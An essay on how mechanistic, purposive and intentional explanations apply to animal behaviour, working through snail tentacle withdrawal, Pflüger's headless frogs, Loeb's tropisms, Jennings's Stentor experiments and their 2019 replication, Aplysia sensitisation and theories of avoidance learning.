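# Mechanism, purpose and projection in explaining what animals and machines do

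## Three ways to explain why an animal pulls away

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about which kinds of explanation suit the behaviour of animals and, more recently, machines. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, their states and the causal steps between them, without mentioning a goal. In a purposive, or teleological, explanation, the behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about some result. An intentional explanation is a purposive explanation that cites what the system believes and wants. People who distrust talk of purposes and beliefs often dismiss it as "merely projection", meaning roughly that observers have read their own minds into the thing they are observing. The phrase covers several different claims, and the example of a very simple animal is enough to distinguish them.

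### One touch on the horn

When something touches the tip of a garden snail's upper horn, the horn bends and pulls back. Biologists call the horn a tentacle and the movement a withdrawal, which means moving away from a harmful or sudden stimulus that is already present.

In *Neural Circuit Mediating Tentacle Withdrawal in Helix aspersa*, Prescott, Gill and Chase (1997) traced the causal steps in nervous tissue removed from the snail. The snail's nose is at the tip of the tentacle. A touch there sends signals to the tentacle ganglion, a knot of nerve cells inside the tentacle, and some of the excitation probably goes from there straight to the muscles. The ganglion also turns a brief stimulus into a prolonged discharge, which travels along the olfactory nerve to the cerebral ganglion in the head. There it excites a giant motor neuron, C3, and many smaller ones. C3 has branches to the muscles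 that retract the tentacle and to those that bend it, so one cell can start and coordinate both movements. From lesion experiments, the researchers estimated that C3 accounts for 85% of the central nervous system's contribution to retraction. Stimulating C3 alone made the muscles contract fully.

Anyone who explains the withdrawal this way is claiming that these parts exist, that the events happen in this order, and that cutting or stimulating a given cell will change the movement in a given way. Experiments can show any of these claims to be wrong. The claims don't imply that the response is rigid. *Sites of Plasticity in the Neural Circuit Mediating Tentacle Withdrawal* (Prescott and Chase, 1999) reports that varying how the animal was stimulated could weaken the withdrawal (habituation) or strengthen it (sensitization). Habituation reduced every phase of the response, while sensitization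 strengthened only the late phase.

The purposive explanation is that the snail pulls in its horn to protect its nose. *Novel peripheral motor neurons in the posterior tentacles of the snail* (Hernádi, Kiss and colleagues, 2014) describes the horn tips as the site of the main smell organs in land molluscs, so protection is a reasonable guess. But a brief retraction called a twitch may serve to clear odour molecules from the smelling surface, so protection may not explain every retraction.

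The "because" in this explanation is also ambiguous. It may be historical, meaning that snails have the circuit today because earlier snails that withdrew their horns kept working noses and left more offspring. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes a view of this type from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which an action's function is to do whatever earlier actions of its type did that explains why the type persists. Recordings from C3 will not settle the historical claim, because it is about the snails' ancestors.

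Or the speaker may mean that the snail's behaviour is goal-directed, so that it changes suitably when the route to the result, or the value of the result, changes. In this stronger sense, a snail that withdrew to protect its nose would do something else if withdrawing stopped protecting it. Some horn movements seem unlikely to be goal-directed. Hernádi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a horn tip cut off from the central nervous system still made brief contractions and sideways flicks, though these could no longer benefit the snail. The finding does not necessarily apply to the full withdrawal, which runs largely through C3, but it suggests how a movement could have a purpose in the historical sense without being goal-directed.

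The intentional explanation is that the snail believes something dangerous has touched it and wants to stay unharmed. This is a much stronger claim about the snail, because belief and desire are separate states, and each should combine with others to produce different behaviour. For example, a snail that held the same belief but wanted food more than safety should leave its horn where it is. The belief must also be able to be false, as it would be if only a blade of grass had touched the snail.

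In *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice*, experimenters starved 16 pond snails for two days, gave them sugar and then touched them. The touch made the snails stop feeding and draw back, although the sugar was still there. This observation alone does not favour the explanation that they cared more about safety than about food, because a nerve pathway that shuts off feeding whenever a touch is strong enough would produce the same behaviour.

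How much the intentional explanation adds to the purposive one depends on what makes something an agent's reason. Butterfill's example is a man, Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes lilies. On the view that Butterfill calls Mentalist, her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because of the content of some state of his mind, for instance his belief that she likes them. On the view he calls Teleologist, it is Ashwin's reason because his action achieves its purpose in the normal way only if she likes them, and one can grasp that without first knowing anything specific about his beliefs. Now put the snail in Ashwin's place. Withdrawal does its work only if touches on the horn sometimes come from things that do damage. A Teleologist could cite that fact without having looked for any belief in the snail, and a Mentalist could not. (Millikan goes on to define the content of a belief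 by the conditions under which the actions it causes succeed, so the gap between the two views is narrower than it looks.)

Butterfill would probably keep the snail out of this dispute. He starts from the standard division between response behaviour and purposive action. Response behaviour includes reflexes and learnt responses to stimuli, and associations explain it. In purposive action, a creature fits what it does to a purpose, and he thinks infants, dogs and rats do this without reflecting on their reasons.

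### Avoidance, aboutness and feeling

Avoidance differs from withdrawal in that it prevents a harmful event before it occurs. Because the event has not happened yet, it is natural to explain the behaviour by its purpose. But an animal can appear to be avoiding harm when its behaviour prevents nothing. In *Failure of Long-Term Memory Formation in Juvenile Snails*, experimenters gave snails an electric shock whenever they began to eat a piece of carrot. If a snail avoided the carrot for two minutes, the experimenters put a piece close to its mouth and shocked it anyway, so refusing the carrot did not prevent the shock, at least during training. The refusal could be explained just as well by the carrot having become repellent as by the snail foreseeing the shock.

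*Intentionality* (Allen 2001) distinguishes two senses of "intentional". In ordinary speech, an intentional act is one that somebody does on purpose. In philosophy, a state is intentional if it is about something, as a thought can be about Provence. Franz Brentano, who revived the notion from medieval philosophy, was struck that such states can be about things that do not exist, as when a person wants to ride a unicorn. Roderick Chisholm later tried to turn the idea into a test on sentences. "Margaret Thatcher was deposed" stays true if "the first female British prime minister" replaces her name. "John believes that Margaret Thatcher was deposed" may become false after the same change, since John may not know that she was the first. But some sentences that have nothing to do with minds, such as sentences about what is necessarily so, can also become false in this way, and Chisholm himself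 came to think the test inadequate.

An intention is about what one intends, but many states are about something without anyone acting on purpose. Allen counts even the cognitive scientist's notion of information as intentional in the philosophical sense of being about something. So a nerve signal in the snail could, in a minimal sense, be about a touch even if the snail does nothing on purpose. Intentional vocabulary (believe, want, try, fear, intend, deceive) tends to imply both that a state is about something and that something is done on purpose.

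Evidence about withdrawal bears only indirectly on whether an animal is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, roughly whether there is anything it feels like to be the animal, from self-consciousness and from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling action. According to *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, a brief series of shocks at one place on a sea slug's body makes the slug more sensitive to touch, and the increase is much stronger and lasts longer at that place than elsewhere, much as the skin around a wound becomes tender in mammals. The nerve cells that detect injury become more excitable. This is good evidence that the slug's nervous system registers where the harm was. Whether the place hurts is a separate question, and the one that matters morally.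 A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects it with the many billions of animals that people slaughter every year.

Critics often treat anthropomorphism and projection as the same thing. Anthropomorphism is describing something non-human in terms drawn from human mental life, whether rightly or wrongly. Projection is ascribing a mental state to a system because of the observer's own habits of mind rather than evidence in the system. The psychologist Clive Wynne would reject the word "rightly". In *What are Animals?*, he points out that "anthropomorphism" has named a mistake since medieval theologians condemned picturing God in human form. But the neutral definition is more useful, because it leaves room to ask whether a given description is correct. Allen's example is a dog whose owner says it believes a squirrel ran up the tree. Unless we know what dogs can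 tell apart, the owner's use of "squirrel" brings in human associations that the dog may lack. Careful comparisons of dogs and people could show which associations to drop, making the description less anthropomorphic and more accurate.

### From Descartes's machines to cognitive ethology

René Descartes described a mechanism for withdrawal in the seventeenth century. In his account, fire near a person's foot moves the skin, which pulls a thread that runs to the brain and opens a pore there, as pulling a cord rings a bell. "Animal spirits", which he took to be a very fine fluid, then flow through the pore and into the muscles that pull the foot back. Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology*, argues that Descartes had a purely mechanistic psychology of sensation, movement and low-level cognition for both humans and animals, and reserved true mentality for the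 human soul. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists a test of language among his grounds for denying thought to animals.

Charles Darwin's theory made such a sharp line hard to defend. His follower George Romanes argued in *Animal Intelligence* (1883) that when animals show the outward signs that accompany our own mental states, we may infer similar states in them, though with less confidence the more distant the animal is from us. He judged whether an animal had a mind by whether it learned from its own experience to make new adjustments or modify old ones. Much of his evidence was anecdotal. In one anecdote, a snail with its shell wedged in a crack in a rock pulled straight, then right, then left, and came free. In another, reported by a Mr Lonsdale, a snail left its weak companion for a better garden and returned a day later to fetch it. Romanes was inclined to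 see intelligence in both cases, though he regretted that Lonsdale had not repeated the observation as an experiment. In *The Dawn of Reason*, Weir placed both the amoeba and the garden snail under the heading of "conscious determination".

In Wynne's account, the reaction began in 1894, when Conwy Lloyd Morgan asked that nobody invoke a higher mental faculty where a lower one would do. In 1913 John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, called it absurd to interpret behaviour by analogy with human consciousness, and the ethologists, who studied animals in their natural surroundings, were just as strict. In the 1950s cognitive psychologists began using mental terms for humans again. Donald Griffin, who had discovered echolocation in bats, asked in 1976 that such terms be accepted in the study of animals too, and called the new field cognitive ethology.

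Some snails have minds by Romanes's criterion. In *Responses of Withdrawal Interneurons to Serotonin Applications in Naïve and Learned Snails*, experimenters paired a light tap on the shell, which does not normally make snails withdraw, with a puff of air into the breathing opening, which does. The snails learnt to withdraw at the tap, and the nerve cells involved in withdrawal then responded differently to serotonin, a chemical messenger. Finding a mechanism for this learning does not undermine the criterion, because Romanes wanted it to separate mind from inherited reflex. He allowed that mental adjustments might be as mechanical as reflexes, in the sense of following from a chain of physical causes.

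### Four claims in one phrase

A person who calls the snail's fear, or its purpose, "merely projection" may be making any of these claims:

1. The origin claim: purpose-talk arises from a bias in human observers.
2. The falsity claim: the animal or machine has no state that the purpose-talk describes.
3. The dispensability claim: prediction and explanation lose nothing if one drops purpose-talk.
4. The exclusion claim: a complete mechanistic explanation leaves purpose nothing to explain.

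The origin claim has some support, since small children, Wynne notes, credit any self-propelled or animal-shaped object with human agency. The same habit might lead adults to say that snails withdraw to protect their noses. But the noses are at the tips of the horns, and natural selection may well have preserved the reflex because it protects them. In that case, the falsity claim would be wrong, at least about purpose in the historical sense, even though the origin claim was true.

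Suppose instead that no snail has ever been afraid. A gardener who thinks of snails as timid will still correctly predict that the horns draw in at a touch, and draw in further after rough treatment. In *Homolog of protein kinase Mζ maintains context aversive memory*, a standard touch just behind the horns produced 10–30% of the maximum withdrawal, and the response grew after noxious stimuli. So the falsity claim can hold while the dispensability claim fails, at least for people without electrodes to record from the snail's neurons. The gardener is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. But thinking of snails as timid would not lead anyone to expect that sensitization selectively enhances the late phase of the withdrawal.

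A purpose can also be real when it isn't needed for prediction. A physiologist with a full diagram of a snail's circuit might predict every contraction without mentioning protection, even if protection is the reason snails have the circuit.

The exclusion claim does not depend on a premise about human bias. If it is true, purpose explains nothing about the snail's behavior, even when the observers are impartial and their measurements are good. Even if it is false, the snail may still lack beliefs, because nothing in its nervous system functions as a belief. The discovery of C3 does not settle whether the claim is true, because C3 explains how the snail pulls in its horn, and the two sides disagree about whether that leaves anything to explain.

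Each claim therefore needs its own test, and it is easy to lose track of which claim a piece of evidence supports. Wynne discusses a dog that crouches when its owner comes home to find something broken. The owner sees remorse. Wynne suggests that the dog has learnt, through Pavlovian conditioning, that broken objects go with scolding. He has noticed that puppies do not crouch until someone has scolded them at least once over some damage, and that a sensitive dog may crouch over breakages that the owner knows it did not cause. He concludes that "remorse" is vacuous as an explanation and cannot predict behaviour, which is a version of the dispensability claim. Yet the innocent dog's crouching is evidence against remorse only because we would not expect a dog to show remorse for damage it did not cause. Wynne's observations are informal, and he offers the conditioning account as a hypothesis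 that experiments could refute. If the observations hold up, they support the falsity claim for this dog, because explaining its crouching as remorse led to a prediction that failed.

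## Withdrawal explained as reflex and tropism

### The frog that changes legs

A headless frog will wipe a drop of acid off its leg. If an experimenter cuts off the foot it wipes with, the frog will often use the other one. Nineteenth-century physiologists argued about this for decades, because the animal has no brain to decide with.

The natural explanation is a reflex, a movement that a stimulus sets off through a nerve pathway without any decision. The English biologist T. H. Huxley began *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870) with a simple case. A frog's leg jerks away when someone pinches or burns its foot, but it does not move if the sciatic nerve, which runs through the thigh to the spinal cord, has been cut.

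The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger, in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), argued that a pathway of this kind could not explain the change of legs, and that the spinal cord must itself feel and will. He faulted earlier writers for basing this conclusion on the usefulness of the movements, because even a very useful movement may involve no consciousness. He proposed looking instead at what the animal does when its usual movement no longer achieves its result. A mechanism should still respond to the same stimulus with the same steps, because it is finished once it has run through them. If the movement is willed, the animal should replace it with another, because a willed movement is finished only when it reaches its result.

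Pflüger cut off the heads of several hundred frogs below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain. He put a droplet of acetic acid on the inner side of the thigh, just above the knee. The frog bent that leg, stretched out the other and wiped the acid away with the back of its toes. He saw the same movement 40 or 50 times. Then he amputated the lower leg of another headless frog and put acid on the same spot. At first the stump moved as though the foot were still there. The frog grew restless, made several ineffective movements, and quite often ended by stretching the irritated leg, bending the good one and wiping with the sole of that foot. Sometimes it bent the irritated thigh so far that the spot rubbed against its flank. Some frogs never managed to wipe the spot. When one seemed about to fail, Pflüger would press its good foot against the irritated thigh, away from the acid,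 and let go. The frog would then wipe the right place.

He anticipated the objection that acid stays longer on a frog that cannot wipe it off, and that the stronger irritation might simply set off further reflexes. So he repeatedly put acid on frogs that still had both feet, and they kept using the same foot until the nerves in the skin stopped responding. This control is weaker than he thought, because those frogs wiped off each dose, while the acid kept burning the amputees' skin.

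Pflüger was arguing partly against the philosopher Hermann Lotze, who had already claimed that useful movements are built into the body. Lotze's example was coughing. He argued that the mind can hardly have invented it, since someone asked how to get an object out of the windpipe would suggest surgery sooner than a cough. Pflüger replied that one useful movement may be involuntary without all of them being so. Klein (2016) reports in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* that, after the book appeared, Lotze answered that the frog's nervous system had been trained while the frog was whole, and that the headless body was repeating what it had learnt.

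Klein thinks this reply fails, because frogs without brains solve problems they can hardly have met before. If an experimenter lays such a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes. This is a good objection to the idea that the frog relies on a stock of memorised movements, but a weaker one to the idea that it had learnt, or inherited, a general way of bringing a foot to an irritated spot wherever its legs are. A nervous system organised like that would cope with strange positions too, without requiring the spinal cord to be conscious.

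### Huxley's automata

By the 1870s researchers largely agreed on the facts. William Rutherford had reported in 1871 that frogs lacking even the medulla still changed feet. Friedrich Goltz had found that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres would hop round a barrier towards a window when he irritated its hind legs, and would take a new path when he moved the barrier.

Huxley accepted that such behaviour was purposive, but in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) he denied that it was evidence of consciousness. His argument starts from a man with an injured spinal cord, whose feet draw up vigorously when someone tickles the soles. If a man's severed cord isn't conscious, Huxley reasoned, a frog's is unlikely to be. He then extended the point to whole animals and to people, arguing that consciousness accompanies the working of the body as the steam-whistle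 accompanies a locomotive, without influencing the machinery. He thought volition, too, was a sign of changes in the body and not their cause.

Huxley's opponent in Britain was the critic and physiologist G. H. Lewes, who had repeated Pflüger's experiments. Lewes argued that he could find any outward sign of sensation and will in a headless frog, so one must either grant it sensation or lose the reason for granting sensation to an intact frog. Huxley accepted the second option as regards the control of behaviour. He also admitted that he could not refute by logic anyone who insisted that the severed cord had a separate consciousness that could not make itself known to the brain. William James complained that one side could forever "level up" from the frog and the other "level down".

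In Klein's view, physiologists came to side with Huxley because the search for reflexes kept producing results, not because any experiment settled the matter. By 1911 Walter Cannon was telling students in his Harvard laboratory manual that purposive movements need not be intended. He offered Lotze's explanation as probable without citing a study.

Klein is probably right about consciousness. But Pflüger's test also bears on whether the frog's movement depends on its result, which experiments can settle. The movements of the amputated frogs did depend on it, at least in those that found another way to wipe. That is a reason to call the wiping goal-directed, whether or not the frog felt anything. Huxley's steam-whistle analogy does not count against this conclusion, since he was denying that consciousness steers the frog and had granted that the frog adapts means to ends.

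### Loeb's tropisms

Reflex theorists explained how a leg moves. Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist who spent most of his career in the United States, wanted an equally mechanical account of where a whole animal goes. His answer was the tropism, a turning of the body that an outside influence such as light forces on the animal. In *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (1918) he explained it by the symmetry of the body. Take an insect that flies or crawls towards lamps:

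1. The insect's left and right sides mirror each other, with an eye on each side and matching muscles for moving.
2. A lamp on the left lights the left eye more strongly, which causes more chemical change there than in the right eye.
3. Unequal signals from the two eyes put the muscles of the two sides under unequal tension, and the insect turns left.
4. The turning brings the lamp in front, where both eyes receive the same light. The muscles now pull equally, and the insect goes straight ahead.

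For an animal that retreats from light, the inequality works the other way and turns it until the lamp is behind. Nothing in the account mentions a wish to reach the lamp or get away from it. (Valentino Braitenberg later imagined small vehicles that steer by much the same wiring.)

The theory makes predictions we wouldn't expect if we explained the behavior by what the animal wants. If one eye of a light-seeking insect is blackened, its two sides can never balance, so it should circle towards its seeing eye, and several species do. If there are two equal lamps, the insect should head for the space between them, where there is nothing to reach. Some animals do this, but others, including hermit crabs, head for one lamp and ignore the other, so balancing the two sides can't be how all animals steer.

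Loeb's most telling case was the caterpillar of the brown-tail moth. The caterpillars come out hungry in spring and climb to the tips of branches, where the first buds are. Loeb concluded that light draws them there, though an observer would naturally say that they climb to find food. He put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window and fresh leaves behind them, away from the light. They crowded to the bright end and starved there. He also found that light no longer attracts caterpillars once they have eaten, which frees them to leave the bare twig and go down to other leaves.

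This is in effect Pflüger's test with the opposite outcome. When the route to food changed, the caterpillars kept to the old one. Loeb's experiment therefore rules out the idea that each caterpillar climbs in search of food, although climbing usually leads it there. The climbing may still have a purpose in the historical sense, if caterpillars drawn to light have survived because light usually led them to buds.

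### Jennings and the animals that try again

Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist, watched single-celled animals under the microscope and thought that Loeb's scheme did not fit them. Paramecium is a slipper-shaped cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs, called cilia, that cover it. When it runs into an obstacle or a harmful chemical, it reverses its cilia and backs away. It then swings its front end to one side and swims forward on a new course. If it meets the obstacle again, it repeats the whole manoeuvre, and after enough repetitions it usually gets past. Jennings named this the avoiding reaction. (Despite the name, it is mostly withdrawal.)

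Paramecium turns towards the side away from its mouth, wherever the stimulus strikes, so it sometimes turns towards whatever set off the reaction. This conflicts with Loeb's account, in which the side that receives more stimulation determines which way the animal turns. Paramecium escapes by backing up and trying again, not because unequal stimulation steers it.

Jennings found the same pattern when Paramecium gathers in a favourable place. If a drop of weak acid is added to the water, the cells soon collect inside it. They swim in by chance, without reacting. When a cell reaches the edge on its way out, the change to plain water sets off the avoiding reaction and turns it back. The cells accumulate because this reaction keeps them from leaving, although the acid appears to attract them.

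Paramecium's behaviour can still be explained mechanically. In the 1960s physiologists traced the reaction to the cell's outer membrane. A knock on the front end changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium reverses the beat of the cilia. As the cell removes the calcium, the cilia resume their normal beat and the cell swims forward. Jennings had refuted only a particular mechanism. He had shown that an animal can reach the right place without being guided towards it, provided it keeps moving until it gets there and then stops reacting.

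Jennings's observations of Stentor went further, because the animal responded to the same stimulus in several ways. Stentor roeseli is a trumpet-shaped cell, visible to the naked eye, that fastens its narrow end to plant debris and draws in food with the cilia round its mouth. Jennings let a stream of carmine, a red powder, fall on it. At first Stentor took in the powder. Then it bent to one side. When bending did not get it clear of the powder, it briefly reversed its cilia and drove the particles off. Next it contracted sharply down onto its base, stayed there a while and stretched out again. If the powder was still coming, it contracted again. After many contractions it broke loose and swam away.

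Jennings used the same powder on the same animal throughout, yet the response changed, so he concluded that something inside the animal must have changed. He called this its physiological state. He did not claim that Stentor knew what it was doing, although he did think that if an Amoeba were as large as a dog, people would credit it with desires and find it easier to predict.

### The wrong Stentor and the right one

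Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) explain in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* how other scientists came to regard Jennings's Stentor observations as unreliable. In 1967 two behaviourists, Reynierse and Walsh, tried to reproduce the sequence as a case of Pavlovian conditioning, with a prod from a needle as the signal and carmine as the unpleasant event. They could not obtain S. roeseli, so they used S. coeruleus, a relative that strongly prefers to swim. Their animals soon swam away whenever carmine was added, whatever the experimental conditions. Because S. coeruleus left so readily, the experiment could not show what S. roeseli does before it leaves, but the failure still counted against Jennings.

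Dexter and colleagues obtained the right species from a golf-club pond near Manchester. Carmine rarely provoked a reaction in their animals, so they instead used plastic beads two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water containing a little sodium azide. They put each animal in a droplet under a microscope and placed a fine glass needle near its mouth. They then used a tap to release the beads in pulses and filmed what followed. They made 57 recordings on 18 days.

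The researchers gave another pulse when the animal seemed to have settled, without fixing the number in advance. The table of results lists about 130 pulses for 70 animals; 41 animals received a single pulse, and one received 13. Beads could linger near the mouth, and a single pulse often produced several responses in a row, so the researchers looked only at the order of the responses and did not try to match each one to a pulse.

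Few animals went through the whole of Jennings's sequence. To look for an order in their responses, the researchers compared how often one came before another with the even split expected by chance. All 44 animals that detached had contracted first, which is 6.6 standard deviations above an even split. Thirty of them had bent their bodies or altered their cilia before detaching (2.4 standard deviations above). In a different but overlapping group of 44 animals, which both contracted and either bent their bodies or altered their cilia, 40 contracted later (5.4 standard deviations above).

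The last of these results is the most convincing. The first two depend on the assumption that, without a hierarchy, an animal would have an even chance of showing a given response before it left, and there is no special reason to expect that of a response as common as contraction. The last result does not need this assumption because it compares which of two responses came first. Contraction was so frequent that it would often have come first if the order had been random.

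The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They did not watch each animal undisturbed for a fixed period, though in the footage from before the first pulse only 10 of the 70 did anything on the list, nearly always bending or a change in the cilia. Sodium azide is a poison, and it may have built up over several pulses. Jennings's argument depends on the stimulus staying the same while the response changes, so if the poison was accumulating, part of the change was outside the animal.

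The result that attracted most notice concerns whether the animal contracts again or detaches. Dexter and colleagues plotted the share of animals still attached after each successive contraction, and it fell by about half each time. If *p* is the chance of detaching after any one contraction, then the share still attached after *k* contractions should be (1 − *p*)^*k*. The curve they fitted declines at a rate of 0.689 per contraction, so *p* = 1 − e^(−0.689), or 0.50. The animals behaved as if they had an even chance of detaching after every contraction, regardless of how many had come before.

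The fit uses only the 44 animals that detached and leaves out the other 26, including one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse and stayed where it was. Across all 70 animals, the table shows roughly four contractions for every detachment, which puts the chance of detaching nearer to one in four, so the coin may not be fair. The more interesting claim is that earlier contractions don't change the chance of detaching. A Stentor that kept track of its failures should become more likely to leave with each one, and the curve shows no sign of that. Jennings was right about the order of the steps, but he may have been wrong to describe the last one as the animal finally giving up.

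### From touch to muscle in Aplysia

Nobody yet knows which molecules produce the sequence in Stentor. Dexter and colleagues suggest the cell's excitable membrane and the skeleton beneath it as likely places to look. Biologists know most of the steps behind withdrawal in Aplysia, a large sea slug whose nerve cells are big enough to identify one by one. Eric Kandel and his collaborators have studied it since the 1960s.

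Aplysia breathes through a gill on its back, next to a spout called the siphon. A light touch on the siphon makes the animal pull in both. The touch excites sensory neurons that end in the abdominal ganglion. Some of these connect directly to the motor neurons that contract the gill, and others act on them through intermediate cells. A sensory neuron releases the transmitter glutamate at its junction, or synapse, with a motor neuron. If enough glutamate arrives, the motor neuron fires and the muscle contracts.

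The withdrawal habituates with repeated light touches, as the garden snail's can. Kandel and Vincent Castellucci found that in Aplysia much of the change occurs in the endings of the sensory neurons. Each impulse releases less glutamate than the one before, while the motor neuron remains just as sensitive to glutamate. Muscle fatigue does not explain the change either, since the gill contracts strongly again after a shock to another part of the body.

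A shock to the tail sensitises the withdrawal by exciting cells that release serotonin onto the endings of the siphon's sensory neurons. Inside those endings, serotonin raises the level of a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, which activates an enzyme, protein kinase A. The enzyme closes certain potassium channels. Potassium leaving the cell normally ends an impulse, so each impulse now lasts longer. More calcium enters, and the ending releases more glutamate, so the next touch on the siphon produces a bigger withdrawal. After repeated shocks, the enzyme also switches on genes in the cell nucleus, and the sensory neurons grow new connections, so the heightened response can last for weeks.

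Even here the diagram is incomplete. Optical recordings show hundreds of neurons active in the ganglion during a single withdrawal, far more than the textbook circuit contains. But the account explains much that calling the slug frightened would not. It predicts which drugs will block sensitisation and which synapse will change, and it explains why one shock is forgotten sooner than several.

The circuit just described explains a change in the strength of one movement. The slug withdraws its gill more or less vigorously, and nothing in the circuit would lead it to try something else if withdrawal failed. The snail's horn is similar. The slug's withdrawal weakens when a synapse runs low on releasable glutamate, which doesn't require the slug to believe that the touch is harmless.

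### Whether varied means need a different kind of mechanism

Stentor does try something else, and so does the frog, but a mechanism could do what Stentor does. Suppose that each contact with beads adds to a substance in the cell that drains away slowly. A little of it makes the cell bend or change its cilia, more makes the cell contract, and after each contraction chance determines whether the base comes loose. Such a cell would usually bend before it contracted, would always contract before it left, and would stop responding when the beads stopped. The chemistry is guesswork, but the example shows that the observed order requires only a mechanism with several thresholds, rather than the single threshold of a simple reflex.

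In a weak sense, this imaginary cell would be changing its response because the last one had failed, since failure means that beads keep arriving and the substance keeps building up. But the cell registers only the beads, and it would respond in the same way if an experimenter delivered them at the same moments regardless of what the cell did. Testing whether real Stentors are any different would require comparing animals whose bending stops the beads with partners that receive an identical supply whatever they do. Neither Jennings nor Dexter and colleagues made that comparison.

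Pflüger's experiment comes closer to it. He put acid on the same spot on his frogs and varied whether the usual movement could remove it. The simplest mechanical explanation is again that lasting irritation sets off further movements until one of them ends it. Pflüger took a mechanism to be a fixed link between one patch of skin and one set of muscles, so his test does not exclude a mechanism that keeps acting until the irritation stops.

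Still, the frog needs more than the list of responses that would be enough for Stentor. Its foot goes to the acid even when a leg is missing or sticking up in the air. Adding more fixed movements to the list would be a poor way to achieve this, because there are an enormous number of possible positions. The spinal cord must somehow combine signals about where the irritation is with signals about where the legs are to produce a movement. That requires a mechanism organised differently from a list, whatever its length.

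Pflüger would not have objected to calling the response a mechanism. He regarded consciousness as a function of nervous tissue, subject to law like everything else in nature, and he complained that his opponents looked for mechanism only in the muscles and their nerves. But he needed a reason to think that a spinal cord organised in this way must also feel the acid, and he did not have one.

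## Avoidance learning and the tests for acting on a goal

Early in the twentieth century, the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev turned people's withdrawal from a shock into avoidance of it. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes the set-up. A person laid one hand on two electrodes, one under the palm and one under a finger. A bell rang, and two seconds later a mild shock followed unless the person had lifted the finger, which broke the circuit. At first people lifted the finger by reflex when they felt the shock, but within a few trials they were lifting it when the bell rang.

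Bekhterev treated this as a conditioned reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs at the sound of a metronome. So did Watson, who brought the experiment to American psychology. But *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories of avoidance, points to two differences. Pavlov's dogs salivated automatically at the metronome, as they did at food, while in avoidance the experimenter usually picks a voluntary movement. And the dogs got food whether or not they salivated, but someone who lifts the finger in time gets no shock.

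The second difference makes avoidance puzzling. If the bell keeps ringing and no shock follows, a Pavlovian reflex to the bell should die out. Reward doesn't obviously explain the behaviour either, since nothing follows a successful response that could strengthen it. The absence of shock could be the reward, but *Safety out of control* notes that this absence is everywhere. A rat goes without shocks nearly all the time, whatever it is doing, so it is unclear why their absence should strengthen lever-pressing and not grooming.

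A shock that never happens cannot cause the avoidance response, so the cause must be something already present in the animal or its surroundings. Theories of avoidance disagree about what that is.

### Fear, relief and expectation

The best-known answer is two-factor theory, which the American psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed in the 1940s. In one example, a rat can cancel a shock by pressing a lever while a warning tone is on. The first factor is Pavlovian. In early trials the shock follows the tone, so the rat comes to fear the tone. The second factor is relief. Pressing the lever turns off the tone and the fear subsides, which rewards the press much as food would.

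If Mowrer was right, the rat is getting away from a sound that is already present and frightens it, rather than acting on any knowledge about shocks to come. On his theory, avoidance is therefore a kind of withdrawal.

Rats also readily learn to avoid shocks that come without any external warning. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a procedure, devised by Murray Sidman, in which a rat gets a shock unless it jumps a barrier within, say, 20 seconds of its last jump. Mowrer's theory can explain this learning if the passage of time serves as the warning. Fear would grow as the seconds pass, and each jump would reset it.

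Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, removed that signal too. Their shocks came at random, and pressing a lever only made them less frequent. In one condition described in textbooks, 30% of two-second intervals ended in a shock if the rat did nothing, or nine shocks a minute. A press lowered this to 10%, or three a minute, until the next shock restored the higher rate. A shock could still come immediately after a press. The researchers obtained 15 learning curves from 16 rats. Some rats immediately began pressing more and others did so after a delay, and the increase could be rapid or gradual.

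Herrnstein and Hineline's result shows that avoidance needs neither a warning signal nor a regular interval. It is less clear that the result shows avoidance needs no fear. Fewer shocks follow a press than follow doing nothing, so the feel of pressing the lever could become slightly reassuring. Two Polish physiologists, Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, had already worked out a theory of this kind from experiments in the 1930s. They held that anything that regularly accompanies a successful response comes to inhibit fear, and so rewards the response. Psychologists now call such a stimulus a safety signal.

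Persistence is a harder problem for Mowrer's theory. Once a rat avoids every shock, the tone no longer precedes shocks, so the fear should fade. Without fear, pressing brings no relief, so the rat should stop pressing, receive some shocks, become afraid again and resume. But in the early 1950s Richard Solomon and his colleagues found that dogs trained with severe shocks went on jumping a barrier for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped. In 1963 Leon Kamin and colleagues measured fear separately, by playing the warning signal while rats worked for food and seeing how much it disrupted them. Rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row were more practised at avoidance than rats that had avoided nine, but the signal disrupted them less.

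In the theory's defense, Solomon argued that a dog that jumps quickly cuts the signal short, so it never hears enough to learn that the signal is harmless. This could explain why some fear survives, but it doesn't easily explain why avoidance holds steady or improves while the measured fear declines.

In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed instead that a trained animal expects no shock if it responds, expects a shock if it doesn't, and prefers no shock. On this account, the expectations and the preference drive the response. Fear accompanies it, especially at first, but does not cause it. Avoidance persists because each successful response confirms the first expectation, and the animal never waits long enough to test the second. Blocking the response while the signal is on should therefore stop the behaviour, because the animal finds out that no shock comes even when it doesn't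 respond. Blocking does tend to make avoidance end sooner, and the animals may still show fear of the signal after they have stopped avoiding.

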